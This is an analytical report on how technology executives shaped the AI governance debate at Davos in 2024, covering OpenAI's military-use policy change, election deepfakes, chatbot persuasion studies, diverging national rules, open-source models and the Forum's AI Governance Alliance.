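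OpenAI had loosened another of its rules five days earlier. Until 10 January, its usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed that the new version still forbade users to develop or use weapons but no longer mentioned the military. In Davos, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said many people had thought the "blanket prohibition" ruled out uses that OpenAI supported. The company was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity tools, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC San Diego.

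Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the new policy stressed compliance with the law over safety, and that much military activity is lawful. Her reading has held up. In early 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems under a contract that permits their use "for all lawful purposes", subject to certain safeguards. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract at least binds both sides, unlike OpenAI's 2023 rule, which the company could delete without telling anyone.

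### What AI did to the elections

Twenty companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord on election deepfakes at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. They promised to develop ways to detect and label deceptive AI content about candidates and voting, and to respond when it spread on their platforms. The accord was voluntary and did not oblige them to remove anything.

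The election disaster that many people in Davos had feared did not happen. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39. They also estimated the cost of making the deceptive content without AI, and concluded that ordinary editing or hired actors could have produced similar fakes cheaply. The database includes only cases that somebody noticed and reported, so it misses most private messages. The study also did not measure whether any fake changed a vote.

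OpenAI reported that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the presidential candidates, their running mates and President Biden in the month before the American election. The company saw no election-related influence operation that used its models to attract a viral or lasting audience in the United States. However, many of the rejected requests may have been jokes, and OpenAI cannot see what people make with other companies' tools.

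When the Forum held another election panel in January 2025, the moderator, John Harris of Politico, said that manipulation had not defined the election year, but wondered whether it had been too effective for him to notice. Sasha Havlicek of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which tracks online extremism and disinformation, agreed that no single AI fake had disrupted an election. But she argued that the existence of AI had sharply reduced trust, and that foreign influence operations had increased. Moldova's prime minister, Dorin Recean, described a Russian film showing children in uniform preparing for war in front of an EU flag. Digital Watch's *Truth vs Myth in Elections* (2025) reports that he also said Russia had paid about 300,000 people cash for their votes.

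Newer experiments support Jourová's fear more than the events of 2024 do. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues, voters talked to chatbots that argued for a candidate. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, more than political advertisements typically do. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about ten points. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

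However, the participants had agreed to talk about politics, while most voters would first have to be drawn into such a conversation. Nadella's calm was therefore reasonable for 2024, but Altman's warning about fighting the last war may prove more useful. Fake videos got most of the attention in Davos, but a chatbot that people already consult every day could influence them more, even without producing any fakes.

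### Whether the rules converged

The AI Act contains both halves of Nadella's scheme. For the most powerful models, it makes evaluations and adversarial tests compulsory. But the EU wrote new rules for risky uses such as hiring, where Nadella would have relied mainly on existing law. Other governments went in different directions:

| Government | January 2024 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act agreed but not yet adopted | In force since August 2024; bans on some uses apply since February 2025, duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
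| United States | Executive order and voluntary commitments | Order revoked in January 2025; a new order of December 2025 tells the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws |
| Singapore | Voluntary framework | Law of October 2024 bans deepfakes of candidates during elections |
| China | Binding rules for AI services open to the public | Labels on AI-made content mandatory since September 2025 |

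Hunt's preference for light regulation has gained support in Brussels as well as in Washington. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it proposed August 2028. European companies had complained about the cost, and the technical standards they needed to comply were not ready.

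Teo's prediction about deepfakes was the most accurate. Singapore passed its law within nine months, the AI Act requires labels on deepfakes, and in May 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent. Governments with very different politics readily agreed that nobody should fake another person's face or voice to do harm, but they have not agreed on binding rules for foundation models, where the economic and military stakes are much higher.

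The global agency that Nadella doubted did not come about either. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, but neither can make binding rules. The United States and Britain had already refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration that February. The convergence predicted in Davos has therefore been limited to a few specific harms. Smith was right that the European and American rules of January 2024 had much in common, but much of that overlap ended when the executive order was revoked.

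## How far technology leaders shaped the discussion of AI governance

The claim that technology companies shaped the AI debate in Davos can mean that executives got most of the speaking time, that others adopted their way of describing the problem, or that governments changed their laws as a result. There is strong evidence for the first, mixed evidence for the second and very little for the third.

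### Who got the stage

Four sessions on the official programme dealt most directly with where AI was heading and who should govern it. Three were the panels with Altman, with the researchers and with the regulators. In the fourth, "The Geopolitical Power of AI", Andrew Ross Sorkin of The New York Times questioned three European politicians and two technology executives.

| Session | From companies | From governments |
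|---|---|---|
| Technology in a Turbulent World | Altman (OpenAI), Benioff (Salesforce), Sweet (Accenture), Bourla (Pfizer) | Hunt (Britain) |
| 360° on AI Regulations | Smith (Microsoft) | Jourová (European Commission), Prabhakar (United States), Teo (Singapore) |
| The Expanding Universe of Generative Models | LeCun (Meta), Lee (01.AI), Ng (DeepLearning.AI), Koller (Insitro), Gomez (Cohere) | None |
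| The Geopolitical Power of AI | Clegg (Meta), Suleyman (Inflection AI) | Varadkar (Ireland), Edtstadler (Austria), Kuleba (Ukraine) |

Twelve of the 19 speakers came from companies and seven from governments. None represented a union or a campaign group. The World Economic Forum's transcript lists LeCun as a New York University professor, but he also worked for Meta, and the other four researchers had all founded companies. The panel on regulation had three officials and one industry speaker, from Microsoft, so nobody there could challenge both the companies and the officials.

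Microsoft also ran an event on AI that Thursday with GZERO Media, the company of Ian Bremmer, who had moderated the regulation panel the day before. Bremmer and Smith both spoke, along with Eva Maydell of the European Parliament, the UN's technology envoy and the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, according to GZERO Media's *How is the world tackling AI, Davos' hottest topic?* (2024). Bremmer called the technology companies' talks with regulators a "win", according to GZERO Media's *Ian Bremmer* (2024). The partnership deserves mention whenever someone cites him as a neutral moderator, though he did ask Prabhakar on Wednesday why the White House worked so closely with industry leaders.

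Companies were even more visible outside the Congress Centre. Salesforce and IBM advertised trustworthy AI along the streets, Microsoft set up a café, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the Emirati company G42 sponsored the AI House, according to The Washington Post's *The Davos Elite Embraced AI in 2023. Now They Fear It* (2024). Many of the same shopfronts had promoted cryptocurrency in earlier years. AI House (2024) invited organisations to host private breakfasts and round tables or to sponsor a dinner. Sponsorship did not keep out all critics, as Max Tegmark, one of the industry's best known, spoke at the venue.

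At a lunch hosted by Salesforce, Benioff brought out Altman as a surprise guest. Altman said that the cost of "cognitive services" might fall by a factor of 1,000 or even a million, which would give every child a personal tutor. The musician Will.i.am spoke next and objected that it was easier to raise money for AI than for "human intelligence". Quartz found his message provocative because leaders had talked all week about AI's potential and occasionally about its risks, but had not asked why machines should get the investment before people. His appearance at a software company's lunch suggests that hosts tolerated criticism but chose who would voice it.

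Poorer countries and civil society had sessions of their own. In "AI: The Great Equaliser?", Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, argued that poorer countries had more to gain from AI than to fear, provided that they dealt with digital literacy and the cost of devices. Speakers mentioned AI 112 times in that session, more than in any other that Digital Watch covered. Switzerland launched a network to develop and test AI models for humanitarian aid and the UN's development goals. Alexandra Reeve Givens spoke for civil society on the elections panel.

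Unions were less visible. The head of the International Trade Union Confederation attended, but the most prominent voice on jobs from outside business was Gilbert Houngbo, head of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency that unions govern jointly with employers and states. According to Whiting, he did not expect an "employment apocalypse", although he thought that millions of jobs would disappear and millions of others would appear.

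These speakers therefore took part, but mostly in different sessions from the people building the models and writing the rules. Ingabire could explain what Rwanda needed, but she was not on the regulation panel, where she could have asked Jourová or Smith how their rules would affect the country.

### Whose terms others adopted

News organisations covered the week differently. An Associated Press report carried by Cheddar described leaders trying to profit from AI while limiting its risks, with Altman drawing crowds like a rock star. The Washington Post saw a shift from enthusiasm to fear, and quoted an IBM executive who described the previous year's conversation as "gee whiz". Semafor found silliness on the Promenade and serious argument in less glamorous venues. VentureBeat's *In Davos, Sam Altman softens tone on AGI* (2024) focused on his change of tone.

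The choice of sources varied much less. The Associated Press and The Washington Post each reported the views of five people from companies and three politicians or international officials, and neither article included a union leader or a campaigner. Even the article about fear mostly covered executives' fears. The Associated Press's closing report, *At Davos, leaders talked big on rebuilding trust* (Kinnard and Keaten, 2024), did include a campaigner, Agnès Callamard, secretary-general of Amnesty International. She criticised participants' "weird commitment" to optimism, which she thought served to protect their own privileges.

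A common criticism of AI executives is that they talk about distant catastrophes to draw attention away from present harms and to justify rules that only large companies can afford. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, made a version of this criticism on the geopolitics panel. He said that speculation about AGI had "paralyzed and distorted" the debate in 2023 and had led people to oppose open-source models because of dangers nobody could specify. Clegg had his own interest in defending open-source models, since Meta was giving its models away.

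The criticism applies more to 2023 than to the 2024 Davos meeting. Altman spent much of the week playing down AGI, and The Washington Post found that attention had moved to misinformation, jobs and inequality. Andrew Ng wrote in his newsletter *AI On the Agenda at the World Economic Forum* (2024) that in many hours of conversation about AI and regulation, he had heard only one person bring up human extinction. Ng was pleased, because he considers that outcome overwhelmingly unlikely. Someone who takes the risk seriously could instead conclude that an audience of business leaders had dropped an inconvenient subject.

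Sorkin asked Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Inflection AI and a co-founder of DeepMind, whether the industry's requests for regulation were sincere. Suleyman said they were, "but I think we are all a bit confused". Later Clegg said that hate speech had fallen to about one in every 10,000 pieces of content on Facebook, and gave AI all the credit. Karoline Edtstadler, Austria's minister for Europe, replied that it had been hard work to get there, and objected to relying on voluntary guardrails. When she began preparing a law in 2020, the platforms had told her that they would delete hateful posts themselves and that she needed no legislation, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. European law now requires them to act. The Washington Post had also found in 2023 that OpenAI did not enforce its own policies on political targeting.

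Officials replied that they could not regulate a technology without talking to the people who build it. Prabhakar told Bremmer that the large companies were driving much of the most advanced work, and she also pointed to the White House's wider consultations. She added that the government wanted competition, since training a leading model could cost a billion dollars and so concentrate power. Her argument justifies consulting companies but does not fully answer Edtstadler's, because a company can give regulators the information they need and still prefer promises it can later drop.

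On the panels, ideas moved in both directions between technology leaders and officials. Clegg said that if he were still in politics, he would first push the industry to agree on invisible watermarks for AI-made images and video. Ireland's prime minister, Leo Varadkar, whose country hosts Meta's European headquarters, called the point about detection "very valid". Suleyman, in turn, endorsed the EU AI Act's risk-based approach and wanted to add rules for a system's capabilities, such as how autonomously it can act. The word "governance" suits companies because it includes voluntary measures, but Teo, a minister, introduced it on the regulation panel when she said she was interested in governance and not only in regulation. Prabhakar thanked her for the word and adopted it.

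Politicians also raised problems that the executives had not. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said that a search engine shows people links to different opinions, whereas an AI assistant gives them one answer. He worried that a state could spend billions on filling the internet with propaganda until models trained on that material repeated the state's claims. Suleyman expected there to be millions of different assistants and advised people to ask who pays for theirs, arguing that an assistant funded by advertising serves the advertiser's interests. Clegg, whose employer relies on advertising revenue, defended advertising as the way to keep services free for people such as a farmer in Bangladesh.

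The executives hardly needed to persuade anyone that AI adoption should go ahead. Speakers in the main sessions debated how to manage it and rarely whether to slow it. According to Africanews (2024), Bremmer said that new technologies usually have powerful opponents, as clean energy does in the oil industry, but that every major company and government wanted to use AI. Edtstadler insisted that Europe did not want to hinder innovation, and French President Emmanuel Macron called himself a "strong believer" in AI.

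### Open models and the lobbyists

The companies disagreed most sharply over open-source models, by which the speakers meant models whose weights anyone can download and change. On the researchers' panel, LeCun argued that basic software platforms, such as the infrastructure of the internet, tend to become open because many people can then inspect and improve them. He said that people would soon get nearly everything they read through AI assistants, so the world would need a variety of assistants for the same reason that it needs a diverse press. He argued that a few companies on the American West Coast could not provide this variety, so groups elsewhere must be able to adapt open foundation models to their own languages and values. He added that legal limits would slow research while "bad guys" would get the technology anyway.

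Ng supported open models but rejected the idea that infrastructure becomes open by itself. He said that chip designs are closed and that a few companies run the cloud services everyone builds on, so governments and voters would have to choose openness. Koller argued that models designed for a few companies' purposes might be a poor foundation for someone working with something different, such as a new kind of biological data. Lee worried that students, professors and hobbyists would have nothing to learn from if all the good models were closed.

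Koller, Lee and Gomez accepted that companies could keep some models closed. Gomez, whose company sold access to its models, wanted a mixed system in which businesses could protect their work. Suleyman, who also kept his models closed, told Sorkin that the reason was "more commercial" than anything else. The speakers' principles mostly matched their business models. Their arguments may still be right, but this match is a reason to check them against the interests of people who were not on stage.

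Nobody on the researchers' panel made the safety case against open models. The World Economic Forum's *Generative AI Governance* (2024), published the same week, briefly makes that case, arguing that wider access means more misuse and that flaws in open models are harder to fix. A company can repair a model it hosts or block a user, but it cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its refusals. The paper also lists the dangers of closed models, chiefly that power and knowledge will concentrate in a few rich organisations.

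Semafor reports that the audience at a formal debate hosted by Politico in Davos favoured open source at first, but closed models after hearing both sides. Without the vote counts, the size of the shift is unknown, and one good debater can sway a small audience. Still, the result suggests that the researchers agreed partly because of who had been invited.

Ng accused some companies, which he did not name, of lobbying for rules that would shut down open source because they would rather not compete with it. He said that in Washington he could "almost feel the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars of lobbyists" working for such rules. In his newsletter, he wrote that big companies were still pushing for testing, reporting and perhaps licensing requirements in the name of safety, but that regulators now understood the problem better.

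Public records are not detailed enough to confirm Ng's figure. American lobbying disclosures list the subjects a company lobbied on and its total spending, but not its spending on each subject or which side it took. Some companies did seek licensing, as Altman had when he proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. The claim that they did so to eliminate open competitors is a judgement about their motives. Other big companies, including Meta and IBM, lobbied on Ng's side.

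The rules of the time were milder than the panel implied. The American executive order required developers to report safety test results only for models above a computing threshold, which probably no released model had yet reached. Small developers therefore had nothing to report, though Thompson suggested that no open-source company could comply with the requirement. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. Neither measure outlawed open models, even if lobbyists were trying to get them banned.

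### The Forum's alliance and the law

The Forum tried to influence policy most directly through its AI Governance Alliance, founded in June 2023. By January 2024 the alliance had more than 250 members from over 200 organisations. IBM Consulting and Accenture, which both earn money by helping companies adopt AI, served as its "knowledge partners" and helped lead its three working groups.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Briefing Paper Series* (2024) lists a steering committee of 17 people. Eleven came from companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Salesforce. Three were academics and three were ministers, from Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. No member came from a union or campaign group, although the foreword calls it vital to give a seat at the table to those who usually lack one. The committee also had no serving official from the United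 States, the European Union or China, the three governments with the most power over AI companies.

The committee's members spoke in several sessions. Smith and Teo made up half of the regulation panel, which the Forum described as linked to the alliance. Ng and Koller sat on the researchers' panel, Clegg and Suleyman were the two executives on the geopolitics panel, and Ingabire spoke on access. This overlap is probably the best evidence that the Forum's corporate network influenced who spoke, although most of these people were prominent enough to be invited anyway.

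The alliance released three papers on 18 January:

- *Presidio AI Framework* divides responsibility for safety among those who create a model, adapt it, use it directly or use an application built on it. It recommends putting each safeguard as early in this chain as possible, an idea that software engineers call "shifting left".
- *Unlocking Value from Generative AI* advises companies to evaluate each use separately before adopting it.
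- *Generative AI Governance* compares national approaches, from the EU's risk-based law to Canada's voluntary code, and asks governments to make their rules compatible.

None of the papers reads like a lobbying document. Shifting left, or adding safeguards earlier in development, puts more of the work on model makers such as Google and OpenAI, whose executives sat on the steering committee. The governance paper cites critics who say that technical standards can move regulatory power from governments to private bodies. It also mentions the fear of "regulatory capture", in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. But a committee that included both Meta and OpenAI was unlikely to take a side on open models, and the papers are not binding. The Stack (2024) complained that the whole meeting had produced calls for guardrails with little on how to build them, and Digital Watch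 found the talk about governance full of clichés.

There is no documented case of the papers changing a law. The World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance*, which uses the body's new name, counts 603 members and lists the body's achievements up to June 2026, all of which are reports and retreats. An official may have borrowed an idea without saying so, but the Forum would have good reason to advertise a law it had helped to write. The clearest practical result is a summit on AI in Africa, which took place in Kigali in April 2025. Ingabire had announced in the Forum's press release on the papers that Rwanda would host it with the Forum.

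The White House commitments, the executive order and the political deal on the AI Act also predated the meeting. Companies helped to shape these texts, as Smith's story about Microsoft's first draft shows, but they did so in Washington and Brussels months earlier. At Davos, they were mostly discussing rules that already existed in some form.

### Davos in 2025 and 2026

The main technology panel of January 2025 had almost the same line-up as Altman's. Benioff and Bourla returned, joined by Ruth Porat of Google and the heads of Uber and the AI company Anthropic. NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, was the only public official. Speed had replaced regulation as the main concern. Rutte said that Ukraine could fight with equipment that scored six or seven out of ten, while NATO waited for a nine. Porat wanted Western democracies to stay ahead in AI, according to Digital Watch's *Technology in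 the World* (2025). Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but also warned that authoritarian governments could use AI for surveillance and that AI might increase inequality. Critical discussion again took place largely at side events. *AI in a Democratic Society* (2025), from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, describes a panel on AI and democracy that the institute held with the House of Kosova, with speakers from universities and civil society.

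President Trump's demand for Greenland overshadowed the January 2026 meeting. AI had been one of the four themes in 2024, but none of the five questions that organised the 2026 programme mentioned AI. The closest was how to deploy innovation "at scale and responsibly". The AI Governance Alliance had by then dropped, or was about to drop, "Governance" from its name, and the two reports it published that month dealt with how companies adopt AI and how countries can invest in their own.
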